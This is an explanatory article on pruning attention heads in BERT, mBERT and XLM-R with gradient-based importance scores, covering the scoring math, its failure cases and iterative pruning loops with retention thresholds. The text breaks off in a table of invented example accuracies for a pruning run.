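# Finding task- and language-specific subnetworks by pruning attention heads with gradient-based importance scores

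## What is an attention head, and what does pruning one mean?

Attention-head pruning is a method for finding a small part of a trained language model that still works. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains several parallel units called attention heads. In 2019 researchers found that switching off a single head usually had almost no effect on the quality of a model's output. That suggested keeping only the heads that a particular job needs, such as judging the sentiment of English sentences or spotting paraphrases in German. The remaining heads form a subnetwork, which engineers want because it is smaller and can be cheaper to run. Researchers who study how models work hope that comparing the subnetworks of two tasks, or of two languages, will show which parts of the model each one uses, though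 the evidence for this is mixed.

### Inside a transformer layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer revises these vectors in two steps. The attention step moves information between positions, so the vector for "bank" can include information from "river" a few words earlier. The feed-forward step applies the same small network to each position separately. Each step adds its result to its input vector instead of replacing it (a residual connection), so the vectors would still pass to the next step if an attention step contributed nothing. This is partly why a transformer can still work after some of its parts are removed.

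An attention head computes its part of the attention step with four learned weight matrices. Suppose the head is updating a position with vector $q$, and the text's vectors are $x_1, \dots, x_n$.

1. The head multiplies $q$ by the matrix $W_q$ to get a query, and multiplies each $x_i$ by $W_k$ to get a key.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key. A large product means that position $i$ is a good match. It then divides by the square root of the query's length, $\sqrt{d_h}$, which keeps the numbers in a range where training works well.
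3. The softmax function turns these scores into weights $\alpha_i$ by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. The head multiplies each $x_i$ by $W_v$ to get a value, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights.
5. A last matrix, the output projection $W_o$, turns the sum back into a vector of full length.

In one line:

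$$\mathrm{Att}(x,q) = W_o \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i W_v x_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\frac{(W_q q)^{\top}(W_k x_i)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe a head as moving information from one token to another. They note that the formula has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and the values and output projection determine what information is moved.

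### A sum of heads, with a switch on each

One head produces one weighted average per position, which blurs together information from different positions. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran several heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, so that heads could gather different information from different positions. They made each head narrower to keep the total computation about the same as for one full-width head. For example, in a layer with 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers, each head uses queries, keys and values of 64 numbers.

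In their description the layer lays the heads' results end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals something simpler. If one cuts the large matrix into a block for each head, the layer's result is just the sum of the heads' separate outputs. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wrote attention as such a sum and put a mask variable, $\xi_h$, in front of each of the $N_h$ terms:

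$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(x,q) = \sum_{h=1}^{N_h} \xi_h \, \mathrm{Att}_h(x,q)$$

When every $\xi_h$ is 1, the layer's output is unchanged. In most of the experiments, pruning a head means setting its $\xi_h$ to 0, which removes that head's term. This does not affect the other heads in the same layer, but it changes the input to heads in later layers, so the damage from removing two heads may not equal the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

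A masked head still takes up memory and computing time. Saving either requires removing the head from the model. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) does this by deleting the head's block of columns from the output matrix and its slices of the query, key and value matrices. The speedup depends on batch size. When Michel and colleagues removed half the heads from one model, it processed 17.5% more examples per second in batches of 16 or 64, but under 3% more in batches of 1 or 4. The masking method has changed little since then. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) still multiplies each head's output by 0 or 1, and applies similar masks to blocks of the feed-forward network.

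### Loss, fine-tuning and two kinds of pruning

The loss measures how wrong a model's prediction is on an example. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. The gradient contains the loss's derivative with respect to each of the model's weights, or parameters, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A forward pass through the network computes the loss, and one backward pass computes the whole gradient.

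Developers usually pretrain a language model on large amounts of unlabeled text, then fine-tune it on data for one task or language. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned the model by adding one output layer for each task and updating all the weights, which took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors.

Ablation means switching off a component, or replacing its output, to see how the model's behavior changes. Pruning uses the same operation but aims to keep the behavior unchanged.

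Weight-by-weight pruning sets single entries of the matrices to zero, in the simplest case those already closest to zero, while structured pruning removes whole components, such as heads. When Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) tried both on the same model in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, the weight-by-weight method removed 10 to 15% more of the weights on seven of nine tasks. But it leaves zeros scattered across every matrix in a pattern that is hard to interpret. Prasanna and colleagues thought structured pruning had an advantage for analysis because other researchers had already studied what individual heads do.

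Much of this work borrows terms from the lottery ticket hypothesis. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a dense, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone from the same starting weights, in no more training steps. They call this subnetwork a winning ticket because its connections happened to start with weights that make training effective.

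Frankle and Carbin pruned individual weights in image classifiers trained from random starting weights. Fine-tuning a language model starts from pretrained weights instead, so the question becomes whether part of the pretrained model, fine-tuned alone, can do as well as the whole. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) found that it can with 40% to 90% of the individual weights pruned, depending on the task. Prasanna and colleagues asked the same question about attention heads.

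### The models and the tests

Three models recur in this research, all tiny by the standards of 2026. Devlin and colleagues at Google trained BERT on English books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding 15% of the tokens and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) was trained the same way on Wikipedia in 104 languages. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes XLM-R, which was trained on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages. The pruning work uses the smaller "base" version of XLM-R.

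| Model | Languages | Layers × heads | Vocabulary | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 12 × 12 = 144 | 30,000 | 110 million |
| mBERT | 104 | 12 × 12 = 144 | 110,000 | 172 million |
| XLM-R base | 100 | 12 × 12 = 144 | 250,000 | 270 million |

The three models differ in size almost entirely because of their vocabularies. XLM-R base stores a vector of 768 numbers for each of 250,000 tokens, which comes to 192 million parameters. The layers are about the same size in all three models, so mBERT and XLM-R base have as many heads for a hundred languages as BERT has for English.

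The tests are collections of labeled examples:

- GLUE, by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), gathers nine English tasks on sentences or pairs of sentences, among them judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, and whether one sentence follows from another.
- XNLI, by Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), gives pairs of sentences in 15 languages and asks whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither.
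- PAWS-X, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), asks in English and six other languages whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" are not.

While developing XLM-R, Conneau and colleagues trained models of one fixed size on more and more languages. Average accuracy on XNLI fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Languages that share a model can evidently interfere with each other, and if they rely on different heads, it might be possible to separate them.

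### Removing heads one at a time

The idea of pruning a language model's heads by their importance goes back to experiments that Michel and colleagues ran in 2019. They removed heads from two trained models at test time, without any retraining. One was BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, the large English entailment dataset that XNLI extends. The other was an English-to-French translation model, with a six-layer encoder that processes the English sentence and a six-layer decoder that produces the French one. Each of its attention layers has 16 heads. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's output matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

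Michel and colleagues switched off each of the encoder's 96 heads in turn and measured BLEU, which was 36.05 for the intact model. Only 8 removals changed the score significantly (p < 0.01), and half of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 points and the largest gain was 0.24. Even these 8 results call for some caution, since 96 tests at that threshold should produce about one significant result by chance. Most single removals barely changed BERT's accuracy either.

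A small test set could produce such a pattern by chance, so they repeated the removals on Reddit comments for the translation model and on a second MultiNLI set, drawn from different genres, for BERT. Heads whose removal had a larger effect on one dataset tended to have a larger effect on the other, with a correlation above 0.5 for both models.

They then removed all but one head from a single layer, leaving the other layers whole. In BERT, keeping only a layer's best head never caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy; the largest drop was just under one percentage point. Most layers of the translation model also needed only one head. The main exception was the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, where queries come from the French side and keys and values from the English side. Reducing that layer to one head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points, more than a third. Encoder-decoder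 attention is the only route by which the English sentence reaches the French output, but this can only partly explain the drop, because reducing any of the first three encoder-decoder layers to one head did not lower the score.

These figures somewhat overstate how well a single head performs, because Michel and colleagues picked the best head in each layer using the same data on which they reported the score. When they picked it on separate data, BERT still showed no significant drop in any layer. In the translation model, only half of the 18 attention layers could be reduced to one head without a significant change, and the loss in the last encoder-decoder layer grew to 18.89 points. It is therefore fair to say that most layers need only one head in BERT on this task, but that claim is too strong for translation.

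A head may still do something useful even if removing it causes no harm. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one can be harmless while removing both does damage. Michel and colleagues allowed for this by calling most heads redundant "given the rest of the model". In *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, a plain-language account of the work, Michel (2020) adds that the one-head-per-layer test has the same limitation, because it cuts heads in one layer while leaving the others intact. The losses could compound across layers, and performance did eventually drop sharply when the team pruned heads throughout the model.

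Ideally, one would test combinations of heads, but there are far too many. Each of BERT's 144 heads can be on or off, which gives $2^{144}$ possible masks, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. There are 10,296 pairs alone, and each would need its own run over the evaluation data. Even testing the heads one at a time takes 145 runs, one for each head and one for the intact model, which Michel and colleagues considered highly impractical. A workable method needs a score that takes little compute and ranks all the heads at once. Michel and colleagues used the gradient to measure how sensitive the loss is to each $\xi_h$, and newer pruning methods such as *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) still build on that score.

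## How does the gradient of the loss score a head?

When an experimenter removes a head, its mask variable jumps from 1 to 0. But the formula for the attention layer also accepts values in between, and setting $\xi_h = 0.99$ turns head $h$ down by 1%. The loss therefore has a derivative with respect to each $\xi_h$. Michel and colleagues scored each head by the average size of that derivative:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

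Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on example $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over the examples in a dataset. A high score means that slightly scaling down the head's output would change the loss a lot on a typical example. Because the score depends on the dataset, the same model's heads can rank differently on English film reviews than on German paraphrases.

### From the switch to the head's output

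Because the layer's output is a sum over heads, raising $\xi_h$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon \, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ to it. How much this changes the loss depends on the gradient at the layer's output, a vector containing the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the output changes. By the chain rule, the derivative for the switch is the inner product of the two vectors:

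$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} = \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{MHAtt}(x)}$$

If the head's output is (2, 1) and the gradient is (0.1, −0.3), the derivative is 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3 = −0.1.

While $\xi_h$ is 1, the head's output enters the sum unchanged, so the gradient at the layer's output is also the gradient at the head's own output. This gives the form that Michel and colleagues arrive at:

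$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)} \right|$$

A head scores high if its output is large and points in a direction that affects the loss. Even a large output scores zero if it is at right angles to the gradient. All the heads in a layer share the same gradient, so their scores differ only because their outputs do.

One switch controls the head at every position in the text, so the derivative for an example is a sum of inner products, one for each position. The score uses the absolute value of this sum, so if the head's output raises the loss at one word and lowers it equally at another, the example adds nothing to the score.

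The score depends on what the head computes, not on how its weights encode it. Doubling every entry of a head's value matrix $W_v$ and halving every entry of its output projection $W_o$ changes the weights but not the head's output, so the score stays the same. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, argues that any pruning score should have this property, because otherwise pruning could remove different parts from two networks that compute the same function.

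### The Taylor argument

Pruning moves the switch all the way to 0, while the derivative describes only small movements near 1. A first-order Taylor expansion bridges the gap by assuming that the loss keeps changing at the same rate:

$$\mathcal{L}(x; \xi_h = 0) \approx \mathcal{L}(x; \xi_h = 1) - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}$$

Removing the head therefore changes the loss by about minus the derivative. In the example above, the derivative was −0.1, so removing the head should raise the loss by about 0.1. A positive derivative means the head is raising the loss on that example, so removing it should help. Michel's plain-language account defines importance as the average absolute change in loss when the head is switched off, which the derivative approximates with little compute.

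Michel and colleagues trace the idea to *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), by LeCun, Denker and Solla, and call their score equivalent to the Taylor method that Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2017) used to prune image-recognition networks. *Optimal Brain Damage* estimated the harm from deleting single weights with a second-order expansion, which includes the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Curvature matters because training pushes the average gradient of each weight towards zero, so in a fully trained network the first-order estimate of the average damage is zero. The head score avoids this problem by taking absolute values before averaging.

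### Why the absolute value comes before the average

Consider two heads and two inputs:

| Head | Derivative on input 1 | Derivative on input 2 | Mean of absolute values | Absolute value of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | −0.28 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| B | +0.05 | +0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Head A ranks first by the mean of the absolute values, but B ranks first by the absolute value of the mean. To first order, removing A would lower the loss by 0.30 on the first input and raise it by 0.28 on the second. The average loss would barely change, but the model could start getting the second input wrong. Keeping A therefore makes sense if the pruned model needs to behave like the original on each example. Michel and colleagues found that taking the absolute value made a big difference in practice, because large positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel.

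In a well-trained model this cancellation affects every head. *Gradient-based Intra-attention Pruning on Pre-trained Language Models* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) defines the same kind of score for any group of weights $w$, as the average of $\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} w\right|$. Setting $w$ to a head's output projection gives the head's score. Training adjusts these weights, and when it converges their average gradient on the training data is zero. The average signed derivative for the head's switch is then also zero, however useful the head is. Fine-tuning stops before this point, but the closer it gets, the less a signed average over the training data reveals about a head's usefulness.

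Because the score uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a head helps or harms, so a head that does a lot of harm gets a high score and stays in the model. For example, a third head, C, with derivatives of −0.05 and −0.07, has the same score as B, 0.06, even though removing C should raise the loss on both inputs and removing B should lower it on both. Harmful heads like B may well exist, since four of the single-head removals in the translation model significantly improved its BLEU score.

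*Entropy Meets Importance* describes the score as conservative because it counts a possible improvement as damage. The paper associates the improvement with negative inner products, but by its own expansion, positive ones predict a lower loss. Some later methods keep the inner product's sign.

### Comparing heads in different layers

To rank all 144 heads of BERT together, one has to compare scores from different layers. Michel and colleagues, following a recommendation by Molchanov and colleagues, first divide each score by the L2 norm of its layer's scores, which is the square root of the sum of their squares:

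$$\hat{I}_h = \frac{I_h}{\sqrt{\sum_{k \in \text{layer}} I_k^2}}$$

Suppose one layer has two heads with raw scores of 0.4 and 0.3, and another has two heads with scores of 0.04 and 0.03. Dividing by the layers' norms, 0.5 and 0.05, turns both pairs into 0.8 and 0.6. Pruning two heads by raw score would remove both from the second layer, for a total loss of 0.07. After normalization, it would remove the weaker head from each layer, and the total loss in raw score would be 0.33. Normalization therefore protects a layer whose heads all matter little, but it can do so by removing heads with higher raw scores from other layers.

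Normalization makes each head's score relative to the other heads in its layer, which also changes which layers lose heads early. In a layer of 12 heads with equal scores, each gets $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29. In a layer where one head dominates, that head gets nearly 1 and the other 11 get values close to zero, so those 11 are pruned first.

Whether scores are normalized within each layer makes a visible difference in BERT. *Entropy Meets Importance* reports scores for CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, rescaled across the whole model to run from 0 to 1. Heads in the first layer score between 0.01 and 0.06, and heads in the last layer between 0.59 and 1.00. Dividing each layer's scores by their ℓ2 norm would rule out such a gap, because every layer would then have the same sum of squares. Pruning by the unnormalized scores removed heads roughly from the first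 layer upwards. The paper attributes this pattern to the gradient score, but the missing normalization probably explains much of it.

It is not obvious whether raw or normalized scores rank heads better. Raw scores would be enough if they predicted the loss accurately, but the prediction gets less reliable as a layer loses more of its heads. Normalizing the scores spreads the removals across layers, which somewhat reduces the risk of emptying a layer that turns out to matter.

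### Computing the score

To get all the derivatives at once, a program creates a table of ones with a row for each layer and a column for each head, multiplies each head's output by its entry, and computes the loss in a forward pass. One backward pass then computes the derivative for every entry. Michel contrasts this with removing heads one at a time, which would take 289 forward passes over the data for the translation model. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the gradient method takes about as much as three forward passes, regardless of the number of heads.

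The loss depends on the correct answer, so the method needs labeled examples. Michel and colleagues computed the scores on the training data or part of it. For the translation model, they used news test sets from 2009 to 2012 and measured BLEU on the 2013 set while pruning.

Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library of language models, distributes an example script that adapts parts of Michel and colleagues' code. By default, the script scores heads on a task's development set, which is held out from training. It then uses the same set to decide when to stop pruning and to measure the final performance. This makes the pruned model look somewhat better than it would on new data. A similar bias arises from choosing each layer's best head on the data used to report its score.

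#### How many examples are enough?

*Entropy Meets Importance* used 32 examples by default and tried seven sizes between 1 and 1,024. It concludes that a modest number is enough, though this conclusion concerns its own score, which combines the gradient score with a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention. The results for the plain gradient score suggest that the answer depends on how much one prunes:

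| Task | Heads removed | Standard deviation of accuracy across sample sizes | Standard deviation across random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 10% | 0.13 points | 0.16 points |
| SST-2 | 50% | 2.30 points | 1.35 points |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 10% | 0.10 points | 0.09 points |
| QNLI | 50% | 2.96 points | 3.51 points |

The number of examples and the seed have little effect on accuracy when few heads are pruned, but both can shift it by a few points when half are pruned. The figures pool all seven sample sizes, so we can't tell from them whether 32 examples work as well as 1,024.

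The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If the derivatives' absolute values vary from example to example by about as much as their mean, the error in each head's score is about 18% with 32 examples and about 3% with 1,024. The smaller sample can identify heads that score far below the rest but will often misorder heads with similar scores. Light pruning mainly requires identifying those low-scoring heads, so this rough estimate is consistent with the table.

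Yang and colleagues had to make do with even less data per score, because their method, GRAIN, removes parts of the model continually during fine-tuning. Recomputing the scores on the whole dataset at every step would be impractical. They compute a score from the current batch and blend it with the previous estimate:

$$\overline{I}_i = \beta \, \overline{I}_{i-1} + (1 - \beta) \, I_i$$

Here $I_i$ is the score from the batch at step $i$, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the estimate changes. Averaging limits the influence of a single unusual batch, but it includes older scores that were computed on slightly different versions of the model.

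The choice of loss also matters. In GRAIN, Yang and colleagues train the pruned model to match a larger model's predictions and internal vectors, but they compute the importance scores only from the loss on predictions. Including the other loss would give high scores to parts that help imitate the internal vectors, even if those parts don't affect the answers.

#### Does public code take the absolute value per example?

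The definition takes the absolute value of each example's derivative separately, but the Hugging Face script takes it once per batch, after the backward pass has combined the examples. The two methods give the same score at the script's default batch size of 1, but increasing the batch size to save time changes the score. If the two inputs in the earlier table form one batch, head A gets 0.01 and head B gets 0.06, which is the cancellation that the absolute value should prevent. Giving each example its own copy of the mask variables avoids this, because the backward pass then returns a separate derivative for each example.

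There may be a second problem. In a post on Hugging Face's forum, *BERTology compute_heads_importance without zero grad*, a user reports that the script never resets the mask's gradients between batches. PyTorch, the library it runs on, adds each new gradient to the old one by default. If the report is right, the script takes the absolute value of a running total, even at a batch size of 1. With the inputs from the table, A's running totals are 0.30 and 0.02, while B's are 0.05 and 0.12. A still scores higher, with 0.32 against 0.17. But after three passes through the same two inputs, B scores higher, with 1.23 against 1.08. On a long dataset, the script would thus tend to give higher scores to heads whose derivatives keep the same sign, and the order of the examples would affect the result.

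The script's other departures from the formula don't change the ranking of the heads. It divides by the number of tokens instead of the number of examples, and after normalizing by layer it rescales all the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

### Where a first-order score fails

Suppose the loss depends on one head's switch as $\mathcal{L} = (1 - \xi)^2$. The loss is 0 with the head on ($\xi = 1$) and 1 with the head off ($\xi = 0$). The derivative is $-2(1 - \xi)$, which is 0 at $\xi = 1$ because the loss is at its minimum there. The head therefore gets the lowest possible score, even though removing it raises the loss by 1.

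The second-order term captures what the slope misses:

$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(1) \approx -\mathcal{L}'(1) + \tfrac{1}{2} \mathcal{L}''(1)$$

In the example the second derivative is 2, so the estimate is 0 + 1 = 1, which is exact because the loss is quadratic. For other losses, evaluating the second derivative at a suitable point between 0 and 1 would make the formula exact, but there is no general way to know that point in advance.

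Asiaee gives a general version for replacing any part of a network. If the replacement changes the part's output by $\delta$, the estimated change in loss is the average of

$$g^{\top} \delta + \tfrac{1}{2} \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient at that output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Switching off a head means $\delta = -\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$. The first term is then minus the derivative for the switch, and the second is half the curvature along the direction of the head's output. The formula also covers replacing the output with a constant such as its average, which does less damage if the head's output hardly varies.

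Something close to the valley example happens whenever a classifier is confident. Suppose a model with two possible labels gives the right one a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and all the evidence comes from a single head, so that $z = 6\xi$. With the head on, the probability is 99.75% and the loss is about 0.002. With the head off, the model gives each label a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.693. The derivative at $\xi = 1$ is only −0.015, so the first-order estimate of the increase in loss is about 47 times too small. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 0.059, which is still less than a tenth of the true increase. The loss is almost flat near $\xi = 1$, and its derivatives there don't show how steep it becomes as $\xi$ approaches 0. The examples on which a model is most confident therefore contribute least to every head's score, even if some heads are essential to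 that confidence.

Removing several heads brings in the interactions between them. For a set of heads $S$, the second-order estimate is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -\sum_{h \in S} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{h \in S} \sum_{k \in S} \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h \, \partial \xi_k}$$

The terms with $h \neq k$ measure how removing one head changes the effect of removing another, and a score that treats each head separately omits them. Asiaee found substantial interactions of this kind among the units of a small image classifier, and found that recomputing the scores during pruning improved the result. Even the interaction terms can miss redundancy. For example, the loss with two interchangeable heads might be $\max(0,\, 1 - \xi_1 - \xi_2)^2$. Every first and second derivative is zero while both heads are on, but removing both raises the loss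 from 0 to 1.

Second-order scores also require a lot of computation. Finding all the second derivatives for BERT's 144 mask variables takes about 144 extra passes, roughly as many as removing each head in turn. Removing each head is then the better way to score heads individually, because it gives the exact change in loss.

### A bound on the increase in loss

*Entropy Meets Importance* uses the second-order term to prove a limit on how much harm pruning can do. Let $A_h$ be the result of head $h$ before the output projection, and let $\beta$ be the largest curvature of the loss in any direction of the layer's combined head results. Then masking any set of heads in the layer raises the average loss by at most

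$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \le \sum_h (1 - \xi_h) \, I_h + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_h (1 - \xi_h) \, \mathbb{E}\|A_h\|^2$$

The factor $1 - \xi_h$ is 1 for a removed head and 0 for a head that stays, so both sums include only the removed heads. The proof starts from the second-order expansion. Its first-order part is minus the sum of the removed heads' signed derivatives, which is at most the sum of their absolute values, and this gives the scores $I_h$. For the second-order part, the layer concatenates the heads' outputs, so the squared length of the total change is the sum of the squared lengths of the removed outputs. Multiplying this sum by $\beta/2$ gives a worst-case bound that includes the interactions between heads.

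For a given number of heads to remove, choosing those with the lowest scores minimizes the first sum. The bound therefore supports this method only if the second sum is small or similar for all heads. The paper argues that the second sum is usually small because transformers limit the size of their internal vectors. But this argument also depends on the assumption that every head's gradient stays well above zero and is not at right angles to the head's output. Heads with large outputs but low scores violate that assumption, and their low scores cause them to be pruned early.

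For the confident classifier, nearly all of the bound comes from the second sum and almost none from the importance score. The curvature of a two-label loss is never more than 1/4, so with a head output of 6 the bound is $0.015 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 36$, or about 4.5, which is above the true increase of 0.69. The paper's statement of the result has a gap, because it defines $\beta$ by the curvature of the intact model. Here that gives a bound of only 0.059, which is below the true increase. For the bound to be valid, $\beta$ has to be at least as large as the curvature everywhere on the path from the intact model to the pruned one.

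The paper provides such a value of $\beta$ by assuming that the model's final label scores are the layer's head outputs multiplied by the output projection matrix. The curvature is then at most a quarter of that matrix's squared norm with two labels, and at most half of it with more. These values do not carry over to BERT, where a feed-forward network follows every attention layer and further attention layers follow most of them. The bound also covers only the heads of a single layer and uses raw importance scores, so it does not justify ranking heads across the whole model by normalized scores, which is what Michel and colleagues did.

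The case for the score therefore rests on experiments. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from across the model in order of $I_h$, the model kept more of its performance than when they ranked heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone. This may be partly because accuracy and BLEU change only when an output changes, while the loss also changes with smaller shifts in the model's probabilities. Scores computed on the intact model still become less accurate as more heads are removed, because each removal changes the inputs and gradients of the remaining heads.

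## How does repeated pruning turn scores into a subnetwork?

Importance scores rank the heads but don't determine how many to remove. The usual approach is to remove a few of the lowest-ranked heads, test the model, and repeat until performance falls too far. The scores also tend to become less accurate as the model loses heads, and testing along the way limits the damage from these errors.

### The pruning loop

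1. Fine-tune the whole model on the task, or on the task's data in one language. Measure its performance on a development set and multiply it by the retention threshold, such as 0.95, to get the lowest acceptable performance.
2. Compute the importance score of every head.
3. Set the mask variables of the lowest-scoring 10% of heads to 0.
4. Measure the masked model's performance on the development set.
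5. If performance is still acceptable, save the mask and start another round.
6. If it isn't, discard the latest mask and keep the last one that passed.

The model's weights stay fixed during the loop, and only the mask changes. The procedure is greedy and never restores a pruned head, even if later removals would make it useful again.

Prasanna and colleagues stopped pruning at 90% of the full model's performance, and two later papers used 95%. *Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks* (Choenni, Garrette and Shutova, 2022) pruned mBERT in seven languages for dependency parsing, which finds the grammatical links between the words of a sentence. *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (Choenni, Shutova and Garrette, 2023) pruned XLM-R for entailment, paraphrase and product-review tasks, each in five languages. Michel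 and colleagues set no threshold because they wanted to see how performance changed as they removed more heads.

The papers also differ in whether they return to step 2 after each round or keep using the first ranking. Michel and colleagues call their method iterative, but they describe sorting all the heads once and then removing them in that order. In Michel's plain-language account, "10% pruned" means the 10% of heads with the lowest scores, which supports this reading. Hugging Face's example script recomputes the scores under the current mask after every round, although Hugging Face describes its head-pruning features as mainly adapted from Michel's work.

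| Source | Threshold | Removed per round | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | None | 10% of heads | Apparently one fixed ranking |
| Prasanna and colleagues | 90% | 10% of heads and one feed-forward block | Apparently new each round |
| Choenni and colleagues, 2022 | 95% | 10% of heads | Not specified |
| Choenni and colleagues, 2023 | 95% | 10% of heads | Not specified |
| Hugging Face script | Chosen by the user | 10% of heads by default | New each round |

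### What does 90% of performance mean?

The retention threshold is a share of the raw score, so its meaning depends on how well a model could do by guessing. Prasanna and colleagues report the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which makes it possible to work out how much of BERT's advantage over guessing survives at a 90% threshold:

| Task | Most common answer | Full BERT | 90% threshold | Advantage kept |
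|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (entailment) | 35% | 84% | 75.6% | 83% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 51% | 93% | 83.7% | 78% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 68% | 84% | 75.6% | 48% |
| RTE (entailment, small dataset) | 53% | 63% | 56.7% | 37% |

A subnetwork for RTE can therefore pass the test after losing most of the improvement from fine-tuning. Raising the threshold to 95% would keep about 69% of the advantage over guessing on RTE and 74% on MRPC. CoLA doesn't have this problem because its metric is a correlation, and guessing scores zero.

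The rule can fail badly, as it did on WNLI, a GLUE task about what pronouns refer to. WNLI's development set contains sentences similar to those in the training set but with opposite labels, and full BERT gets only 34% right, compared with 56% for always giving the most common answer. A model with nothing left in it can therefore easily reach 90% of BERT's score, and the loop pruned the whole model away.

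### Why compute new scores after each round?

Suppose two heads supply the same information, and the loss depends on their switches as

$$\mathcal{L} = e^{-2(\xi_1 + \xi_2)}$$

With both heads on, the loss is $e^{-4}$, or 0.018. The derivative with respect to either switch is $-2e^{-4}$, so each head's score is 0.037. Removing one head raises the loss to $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, and the other head's score to $2e^{-2}$, or 0.271.

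| Removal | Score just before removal | True increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| First head | 0.037 | 0.117 |
| Second head | 0.271 | 0.865 |

Both scores are about 3.2 times too small, so recomputing them doesn't make them accurate, but it can correct the ranking. For example, a third head might do an unrelated job, with a score of 0.1 throughout, and removing it would always raise the loss by 0.1. If two heads are pruned using only the initial scores, both redundant heads go, because they started at 0.037, and the loss rises by 0.982. If the scores are recomputed after the first removal, the remaining redundant head ranks above the third head, so the third head is removed instead and the loss rises by only 0.217 in total.

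This works only if the two redundant heads aren't removed in the same round. Redundant heads may well have similar scores and so rank close together, and a round that removes 14 heads can easily include both. Removing one head at a time would avoid this but would take many more rounds.

Even then, the scores can miss some redundancy. In the earlier example of two interchangeable heads, $\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\, 1 - \xi_1 - \xi_2)^2$, removing one head leaves the other with a score of zero, because the loss is still at its minimum. Pruning that head next would raise the loss from 0 to 1. The development-set check would probably catch the damage, but the loop then undoes the whole round and stops instead of trying a different set of heads.

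When the Hugging Face script recomputes the scores, it includes removed heads in each layer's norm. A removed head still has a derivative, which measures how the loss would change if the head were switched back on slightly. After normalizing, the script sets the scores of removed heads to infinity so that it won't select them again. A layer can lose all its heads under this procedure. If the norm included only the surviving heads, a layer's last head would always get a normalized score of 1, the maximum, and so would be among the last removed.

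### A run on 144 heads

Ten percent of 144 is 14.4, which the script rounds down to 14. Here is how a run might go, with invented accuracies for a model that starts at 80%:

| Round | Heads off | Heads on | Development accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 144 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 14 | 130 | 80.3% |
| 2 | 28 | 116 | 79.8% |
| 3 | 42 | 102 | 78.9% |
| 4 | 56 | 88 | 76.8% |
| 5 | 70 | 74 | 72.9% |
| 6 | 84 | 60 | 61.5% |

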